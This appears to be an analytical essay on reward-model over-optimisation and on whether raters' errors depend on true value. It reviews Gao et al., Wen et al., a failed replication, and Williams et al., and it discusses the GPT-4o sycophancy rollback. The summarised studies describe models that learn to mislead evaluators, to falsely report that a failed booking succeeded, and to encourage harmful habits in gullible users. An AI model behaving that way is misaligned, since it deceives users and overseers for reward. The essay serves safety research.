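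Best-of-n sampling also makes true value (V) and error (X) negatively correlated. With n = 100, their correlation among the winning answers is −0.69. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is an exception because it reweights V and X separately, which keeps them independent. Real training may not reach that policy, so a correlation measured after training is hard to interpret.

The table lists what independent error can and can't produce when a developer selects by rating or reaches the best policy under a KL penalty.

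| Pattern after optimisation | Possible with independent error? |
|---|---|
| The rating rises more than true value | Yes |
| Answers of the same true value are overrated more than before | Yes |
| True value stops rising | Yes, for some error distributions |
| True value falls from a peak | Yes, for some error distributions |
| True value falls below its starting level | No |

### Over-optimisation against a stand-in for people

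Measuring how true value changes during optimisation takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues avoided collecting them by using the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the true values. They compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold score.

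The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

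Independent normal errors would make β zero. If V has variance 1 and a correlation of r with the rating, the best policy under a KL penalty has an average true value of r√2 · d, which is linear in d. The β term therefore measures a departure from independent normal errors. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart, which independent noise causes, and most of β to extremal Goodhart. Extremal Goodhart could occur, for example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data but not beyond the lengths found there.

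Larger reward models had smaller β, and more training data also reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered much less. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

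Gao and colleagues also work out what might happen if developers collected fresh labels and trained a new reward model several times during reinforcement learning. If each of k rounds covers a distance d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Fresh labels thus add βd log k and leave the α term unchanged. They would help with errors that appear when the model's answers change, but not with errors from selecting on ordinary noise, which are present from the start. The formula can hold only up to some number of rounds, since the gains would otherwise be unlimited.

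### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Heavy-tailed errors could explain the falling gold score even if the errors are independent of true value. To see whether reward models have such errors, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open models, a Pythia 1.4B-based model and Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear from the plots whether they were heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

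Random tokens are a poor model of what a chatbot writes, so they also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. These scores looked approximately normal, with a slight skew towards low values. But a sample this size can't show how scores are distributed among answers rarer than about one in 16,000.

To find higher scores, Kwa and colleagues ran a search that repeatedly changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, while the base model averaged 0.33. This text is so improbable under the base model that using it for just 1% of answers would create a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The average score would rise by only 0.019 (the paper gives 0.026, which doesn't match the scores it lists). With the same KL divergence, a developer could instead keep only the highest-scoring one in about 630,000 of the base model's own answers. So the search didn't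 find the enormous scores at low KL divergence that catastrophic Goodhart requires, though a stronger search might.

These tests measured the tail of the rating U, not of the error X, because the true values were unknown. If the rating is light-tailed, the error probably is too. Otherwise, the error and the true value would both need heavy tails that cancel, which Kwa and colleagues consider possible but unusual.

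### Does the fall show dependence?

Kwa and colleagues reason that over-optimisation would not occur if error were light-tailed and independent of true value. Gao and colleagues did observe over-optimisation, and open reward models appear light-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues infer that error depends on true value. They suggest that policies optimised for high error may activate features in the reward model that are undesirable by the true standard.

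For best-of-n sampling, this inference needs an extra assumption. Theorems 4 and 6 describe the limit, and stronger selection can lower true value before that limit even when the error is independent and light-tailed. Suppose true value is standard normal and a rater reports it exactly, except that one answer in 1,000 gets 10 extra points regardless of its quality. This error is bounded and independent of true value. Answers rated at least 2 have an average true value of 2.27. The average falls to almost 0 for answers rated at least 5, because nearly all of them got there through the 10 extra points, and rises to 2.37 for answers rated at least 12.

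The best policy under a KL penalty shows no such dip. With independent error, this policy reweights the distribution of true value V by e^(V/β). As 1/β increases, the average of V rises at a rate equal to its variance, so it can't fall. But Gao and colleagues mostly trained without a KL penalty, and training need not follow the sequence of best policies as 1/β increases.

A fall in the gold score below its starting level would be stronger evidence against independent error. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In the reinforcement learning formula, the score returns to its starting level at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak. If the best-of-n formula holds beyond d = α/β, the gold score falls below its starting level, which independent error cannot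 explain.

Dependence also explains the fall itself more naturally. The one-in-1,000 error is independent only if the answers that benefit from it are as good on average as the rest. But a reward model is most likely to make large mistakes on strange texts unlike its training data, and these are usually poor answers.

Kwa and colleagues mention two other explanations. Better search methods might reveal heavy tails in the open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones do not. In either case, an independent error could make true value rise and then return to its starting level.

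The experiment concerns the errors of reward models, not of people. The gold score counts as the truth, so the raters' systematic error, T − V, is zero by construction. All the error is R − T, which comes from learning the rater's judgements imperfectly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example of what their design leaves out. A gold model may also misjudge strange texts, in which case its falling score would not measure the real loss of quality.

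In 2026, Aouad and colleagues used a similar design with a much larger gold model (70 billion parameters) and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They report that the gain in gold score grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted the effect of M better than linear or square-root growth did.

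The paper's theory explains why the amount of data could limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If true values are independent normal variables, the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. When every answer suits every prompt, the gain is at most √(2 log(1 + 2M)) standard deviations. Increasing M from 30,000 to 300,000 raises this bound only from 4.7 to 5.2.

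With independent normal error of a fixed size, true value would keep growing with √K and never reach a ceiling. The ceiling alone doesn't show that error depends on true value, because independent exponential error would also produce one. In the theory, error depends on true value because the best estimate for any answer outside the data is the average. This dependence makes the gain level off, but the gain could fall if a reward model confidently overrated such answers.

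### When people judge the trained model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training also makes people's judgements less accurate. They used two tasks with correct answers available. In one, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

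For the questions, the researchers trained one model on a reward model for that task and another on a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. People then judged answers from before and after training without being told which were which. The 35 people who judged the question answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged programs had ten. The evaluation used 250 questions from each task.

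| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators did not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most of them made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

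The last column compares the models only on questions that both got wrong. If approval counts as 1, rejection as 0, and a wrong answer is worth 0, each percentage is the average rating error on those questions, which rises from 0.41 to 0.65 in the first row. Such a rise would occur even if the error in evaluators' impressions were independent of true value, because optimisation favours overrated answers at every level of quality. Independent error explains the lack of any clear gain in correctness less easily, but it could do so if its tail were heavy or if training could hardly change whether answers were correct.

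Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of models trained on the imperfect rewards. This control shows that the models could improve with the right reward, but it doesn't show how much of the other models' shortfall came from human error.

The error in the programming reward depended more obviously on true value. A correct program always passes the two easiest tests, so its error is 0, while a wrong program has an error of 1 if it passes them and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers chose this reward because the students usually checked programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 on average in a pilot study. The reward correlated 0.59 with the students' judgements, almost as much as two students' judgements correlated with each other (0.63). The students' judgements correlated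 only 0.49 with actual correctness.

After training, some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made them harder to read. Training did not always make the wrong programs worse. In four examples from Wen and colleagues, the trained model's wrong program passed more of the full test set than the original model's in two and fewer in the other two.

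### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that faults in the training code caused much of the effect. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's judgement, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. After training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

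A reward model in that position can hardly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If its score R is independent of true value V, the error R − V has a covariance of −Var(V) with V. The error therefore depends on true value, but only because the score carries no information about it. Wen and colleagues found that training on such a score makes arguments more persuasive and leaves accuracy roughly unchanged.

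Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance. Because it did not fall as the reward rose, the choice of model or prompt must also have contributed to the original decline.

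They did not repeat the human evaluation, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. In the code for that experiment, they found that the problem description was cut short in roughly a third of cases and that programs were limited to 384 tokens. They suspect this limit encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

According to the critics, Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, since real evaluators also work with limited information. The published paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as a standard pipeline. The criticism therefore greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

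The criticism is less of a problem for the experiment's finding about raters. Regardless of how the trained models came to argue persuasively, careful raters who had three minutes and could see the whole passage still approved about two thirds of the models' wrong answers.

### Training on feedback from users

Carroll had earlier worked on an experiment in which the feedback came from users and not from paid annotators. In Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down to a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback over several rounds, in four settings:

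- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to claim that it had worked.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.
- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with extreme opinions.

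The original chatbot had behaved acceptably in almost all of these conversations, except some that asked for advice. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The gameable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The trained chatbot encouraged these users' harmful habits and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

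Such an error can be hard to see in the base distribution. Suppose an honest answer is worth 1 and a harmful one 0, and the base model gives harmful answers 1% of the time to all users alike. Ordinary users rate answers at their true value, while the gameable 2% rate harmful answers 1 and honest ones 0. Across all answers, the correlation between error and true value is only about −0.03. A model that gives harmful answers to all gameable users and honest answers to everyone else raises the average rating from 0.970 to 1, but lowers the average true value from 0.99 to 0.98. Among gameable users, the average true value falls from 0.99 to 0.

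Independent error can't produce this pattern, because average true value ends below its starting level. The error is almost uncorrelated with true value across the whole population, but it depends perfectly on true value within a group that the model can recognise. A chatbot chooses its answer after reading the prompt, so the error has to be independent of true value within each kind of prompt the chatbot can distinguish, not just on average across all prompts.

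Williams and colleagues had little success preventing the behaviour. They drew up to 75% of the training data from standard safety datasets, but harmful behaviour fell only slightly. They also used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of making one. The judge had in effect lowered the rating of one kind of harmful answer, and training then increased another kind that still earned approval. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original chatbot and one trained with 2% gameable users.

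The researchers simulated all the users in the experiment and chose what those users would reward. The results therefore show what training does when errors depend on true value in this way, but not how many real users give such feedback. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

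### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real product went wrong in a similar way when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the new version tried to please users with flattery and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained.

OpenAI said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

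Independent error could explain why the update was worse than the version it replaced. Suppose the primary reward has a correlation of 0.8 with true value, and OpenAI adds a thumbs signal whose error is also independent but much larger, so that its correlation with true value is only 0.45. If the two signals measure true value on the same scale and get equal weight, their sum has a correlation of 0.69. With normal errors and the same KL divergence, training on the sum would increase true value about 14% less than training on the primary reward alone. The new model would still be better than the base model, but worse than its predecessor.

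Independent error doesn't explain why the update made the model validate and flatter users, because a noisy thumbs signal would have made the model worse in general. Flattery is the expected result if users give a thumbs up to agreement whether or not it serves them, as in the experiments where people rated sycophantic answers more highly. OpenAI has not released the data that would separate the thumbs signal's effect from that of the other changes, so the claim that the signal contributed rests on the company's own assessment.

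OpenAI's pre-launch checks relied partly on the same kind of rating. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers found that the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because of favourable results from A/B tests, in which a sample of users tried the new version. OpenAI says that such tests track thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and product usage. If users reward agreement, a sycophantic model does well on these measures for the same reason that training made it sycophantic. Testing it on more users makes the result more precise but does not remove this bias.

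## How could independence be tested?

A developer can't tell from ratings alone whether error is independent of true value, however many ratings they collect. Suppose the ratings of a large sample of outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2. Each of the raters below would produce this distribution.

| Rater | True value V | Error X | Average V of outputs rated u |
|---|---|---|---|
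| Noisy | Normal, variance 1 | Normal, variance 1, independent of V | u/2 |
| Perfect | U | 0 | u |
| Perverse | −U | 2U | −u |

Selecting for high ratings works partly with the first rater and fully with the second, but it picks the worst outputs with the third. Assuming that X is independent of V doesn't determine how well selection works either, because the variance of 2 could be split between them in any proportion.

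In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a similar result about inferring what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the person wanted.

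Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour won't reliably find the right one, because some absurd explanations are simpler than the reasonable one. The person might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they did, like the perfect rater, or perfectly irrational and want the opposite, like the perverse rater. The argument depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and they admit that it fails for some contrived languages. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about the person that can't be learned from behaviour.

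Independence is an assumption of this kind. With ratings, though, a developer can sometimes avoid relying on it, because on some tasks they can find the true value by other means, such as running a program.

### What a second rater adds

Suppose two raters score the same outputs, so that U₁ = V + X₁ and U₂ = V + X₂. If V and the two errors are all independent of one another, then

Cov(U₁, U₂) = Var(V).

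In the example, a covariance of 1 would fit two noisy raters, while a covariance of 2 would fit two perfect raters or two perverse ones.

Under the same assumption, two ratings per output reveal much more than a variance. Franguridi and Moon (2025), in *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models*, set out a result from 1967 that recovers the whole distributions of V, X₁ and X₂. It works with the characteristic function φ(t) = E[e^(itV)], which determines the distribution of V. If X₁ averages zero, then

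E[iU₁ · e^(itU₂)] / E[e^(itU₂)] = φ′(t) / φ(t).

The left-hand side contains only ratings. Because X₂ is independent of everything else, it multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels. X₁ drops out because its average is zero. The right-hand side is the derivative of log φ(t), so integrating it from t = 0 gives φ.

The classical lemma requires characteristic functions that are never zero, which excludes many bounded distributions, such as the uniform. Franguridi and Moon describe a later extension that relaxes this condition. The extension doesn't help much with a 0-to-10 form, because if true values span the whole scale, any nonzero independent error would push some ratings below 0 or above 10.

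*Identification of Unobservables in Observations* (2022) gives a version with weaker conditions. Only one rater's error has to be independent of V and of the second rater's error, and the second rater's error only has to average zero at each V. The two sets of ratings then determine how the second rater's error is distributed at each V. So a developer with one measurement known to have independent error could use it to test whether an unbiased rater's error is independent of V, without observing V.

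### When raters make the same mistake

Suppose both raters also make a shared error C, so that U₁ = V + C + X₁ and U₂ = V + C + X₂. Kotlarski's lemma still applies, but it recovers only the distribution of V + C, and adding more raters who share C doesn't separate V from C.

Suppose the true value V has variance 1, and the shared and private errors each have variance 0.5, all independent. Two raters' scores then have a covariance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.75. One rating has a correlation of 0.71 with V, the average of ten has 0.80, and the average of unlimited ratings has only 0.82. A developer who assumed that the raters' errors were unrelated would wrongly conclude that averaging enough ratings gives V almost exactly.

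More generally, if single ratings correlate at r with V and at q with one another, the average of unlimited ratings correlates at r/√q with V. In the programming task from Wen and colleagues, two students' judgements correlated at 0.63, and a student's judgement correlated at 0.49 with correctness. The average judgement of unlimited students would therefore correlate at only about 0.62 with correctness. If the students' errors had been independent given whether the program was correct, their judgements would have correlated at 0.49², or 0.24. Some of the excess correlation may come from nearly correct programs, which count as wrong but which most students would reasonably judge correct.

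Agreement among raters can mislead. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) compared crowdworkers who searched for evidence individually with others who reviewed links that the researchers provided. Those given the links agreed more with one another, but the average of several raters' judgements correlated better with a journalist's judgement when the raters had searched individually. The shared links may have led people to the same mistakes.

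*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how much independent information a panel of raters provides. If the errors of n raters have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. On three datasets in which raters judged whether one sentence follows from others or best explains them, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a ρ of 0.08 to 0.16. Nine AI judges were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones.

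The human figures probably understate shared error. Kohli treats the majority of 100 annotators as the truth, so a mistake that most people make counts as a correct answer. He also simulates each panel by drawing at random from all the labels an item received. The correlation therefore reflects only that some items divide people more than others.

AI judges also share errors with one another, even when they come from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with reference labels. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Ten judges based on smaller open models were less accurate, and their errors had a correlation of 0.21.

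People and AI judges seem to find some of the same outputs difficult. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) is a benchmark of riddles from many cultures. Its human annotators disagreed about whether an answer was accurate in 27% of cases where two AI judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed. The accuracy figures from Shi and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the errors of human committees and those of the Sonnet model.

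Such overlap undermines the common practice of checking AI judges against human labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that an AI that repeats people's errors agrees with them and so looks accurate. An AI can also look inaccurate because the human label is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined the cases where a classifier called Jev most confidently contradicted the human label. Other AI judges gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if their errors were independent. The AI judges may share a blind spot, or some of the human labels may be wrong. Distinguishing these explanations requires answers verified without relying on either group's judgement.

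### A test on outputs with known value

A direct test needs tasks where a developer can measure V, such as programming tasks with hidden tests. V should have several levels, such as the share of hidden tests that a program passes. If V is only "correct" or "incorrect", the error in an approve-or-reject rating can't be independent of V unless the rating is always right.

The outputs should come from the base model, since selecting outputs by rating makes error and value dependent even if they were independent before. Several raters should score each output without knowing which model wrote it, what the hidden tests show or how others have rated it. Averaging their scores leaves mostly systematic error. The developer can then put ratings and V on a common scale and make three comparisons.

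The first is the average error, X, at each level of the true value, V, which should be the same at every level if the error is independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) made this comparison for AI systems, using 15 open models' estimates of quantities. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Measured in powers of ten, the error fell by 0.21 to 0.48 for each tenfold increase in the true answer.

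Mistakes in the answer key can also produce a downward slope. If the key overstates V, the calculated error X is too low by the same amount. If 5% of the variance in the key is error, even a perfect rater will have a slope of −0.05. The limits of the rating scale also push the slope down near the top and bottom of the range, so the middle is more informative.

The second comparison is between the spreads of X at different levels of V. The first comparison would miss the dependence in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, where only the spread of the error varies with true value.

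The third test concerns only the highest-rated outputs. The developer can shuffle the measured errors among the outputs at random, add them to the true values to get new ratings, and compare the average true value of the highest-rated outputs before and after shuffling. In the same example, outputs rated at least 10 have an average true value of 6.9, but the average would be 7.7 after shuffling. Dependence therefore lowers the average true value by 0.8 at that cut-off.

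The developer should then repeat the test on outputs from best-of-n sampling and from a trained model. A correlation between X and V is hard to interpret in these outputs, but an average true value below the base model's would count against independence. For best-of-n sampling, the developer can also use the shuffled errors to predict how much V should rise. If V rises clearly less than predicted, that would suggest that the highest-rated outputs have unusually harmful errors.

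The closest precedent is Wen and colleagues' blind evaluation, which took 150 hours. But V had only two possible values, correct and incorrect, and the pay for programming judgements discouraged accurate reports of confidence. A judgement made at 100% confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while one made at 75% earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong. An evaluator who was 60% sure would therefore expect to earn $5.80 by reporting 100% and $3.20 by reporting 75%. A test of independence should instead use a proper scoring rule, such as a squared-error penalty.

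Passing the test on programs would not show that error is independent for medical advice or research plans. Outputs that a developer can verify are often easier for raters to check too, so raters may do better on the test than on the tasks that matter most.

### How many outputs the test needs

The number of outputs needed depends mostly on how far into the tail the developer wants to look. The first two rows of the table assume roughly normal data and an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

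| What the developer wants to learn | Outputs to rate |
|---|---|
| Whether X and V have a correlation of at least 0.1 in size | About 800 |
| Whether the spread of X differs by 20% between two levels of V | About 240 at each level |
| Whether a trick found in one output in 10,000 exists (95% chance of seeing it) | About 30,000 |
| The average V of the top one in 1,000, to within 0.2 standard deviations | About 100,000 |

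The last figure comes from needing about 100 outputs in the top group. Jain and colleagues' raters judged 25 sentences an hour, and at that pace, rating 100,000 outputs once each would take 4,000 hours. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each task, and a sample of that size can rule out only faults that affect more than about 1.2% of outputs.

Measuring average correlations doesn't remove the need for a large sample. Kohli's estimates of how many independent votes a panel is worth settled after about 200 items. But the rare manipulative answers in an earlier example dominated the highest ratings while creating a correlation of only −0.014 between error and value, which would take about 40,000 outputs to detect.

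A developer could save work by having a reward model score all the outputs and asking people to rate only the top few thousand. This would miss outputs that people overrate but the reward model scores low. Another shortcut is to test a trained model, which produces highly rated outputs directly, so a few hundred may be enough to measure their average value. The result covers only the ways of getting inflated ratings that the model learned in that training run.

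### Which practices reduce dependence?

Blinding raters to the source of an output is easy and removes the error that a model's reputation adds. Reputation may also affect how closely people read. In Morabito and colleagues' acronym task, participants who expected too much of the model submitted text about twice as close to its wording as those who expected too little, perhaps because they checked its output less carefully. But the mix of models differed between the two groups and everyone saw some description of the model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much blinding would help.

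Adjusting ratings for length can make the dependence between error and true value worse. Suppose raters add 0.2 points for each unit of length F, so that a rating is U = V + 0.2F, where V is the true value. Let V and F each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5 because longer answers tend to be better. The covariance between error and true value is then +0.1. A regression of ratings on length gives a coefficient of 0.7, of which 0.5 reflects real quality. Subtracting 0.7F from the ratings leaves an error of −0.5F, whose covariance with V is −0.25.

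The developer should instead regress the error X on length, which requires outputs whose true value is known, or run an experiment that changes only length. For mild padding, the experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that the right adjustment may be close to zero.

Using more varied raters turns some shared error into private error, which averaging can remove. In the earlier example, if this halved the variance of the shared error, the correlation between V and the average rating from unlimited raters would rise from 0.82 to 0.89. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures for a similar reason, but don't test the idea. Averaging can't remove the errors that all the raters still share, and these may depend on V as much as before.

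The best measurements of how much variety helps come from AI systems, and the gains are modest. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging 30 answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been at least 74% if the model had been unbiased on each question. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% relative to teams of a single model, but no mixture was significantly better than a team of the most accurate model. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker judges to six frontier ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 judges. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone.

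Letting raters discuss their answers may increase agreement without improving accuracy. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of debate reduced the differences between models on the same team by 93%, but hardly changed the error they shared on each question. Human raters may behave differently, but having them score outputs before any discussion preserves the information in their disagreements.

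Of these practices, giving raters evidence has the most direct support from studies of people. In the misinformation study, both groups that consulted evidence agreed with the journalists more than raters who did not, and average ratings were best when raters searched separately. Jain and colleagues also found that search results and quotations helped more than an AI's verdict. Extra time alone is less reliable, since doing research made participants in Recchia and colleagues' study more confident even in wrong answers.

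Helping raters by showing them an existing judgement can lead them to make the same errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels suggested by an AI, and those more sceptical of AI overlooked fewer of its mistakes. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters revised existing lists of errors in translations. On average they removed most of the false errors the researchers had planted, but a minority of raters often left them in. Revision also increased agreement between separate groups of raters, which the researchers used as a measure of quality because they had no verified answers. Higher agreement could mean that the groups had corrected more mistakes, or that they had become more likely to make the same ones.
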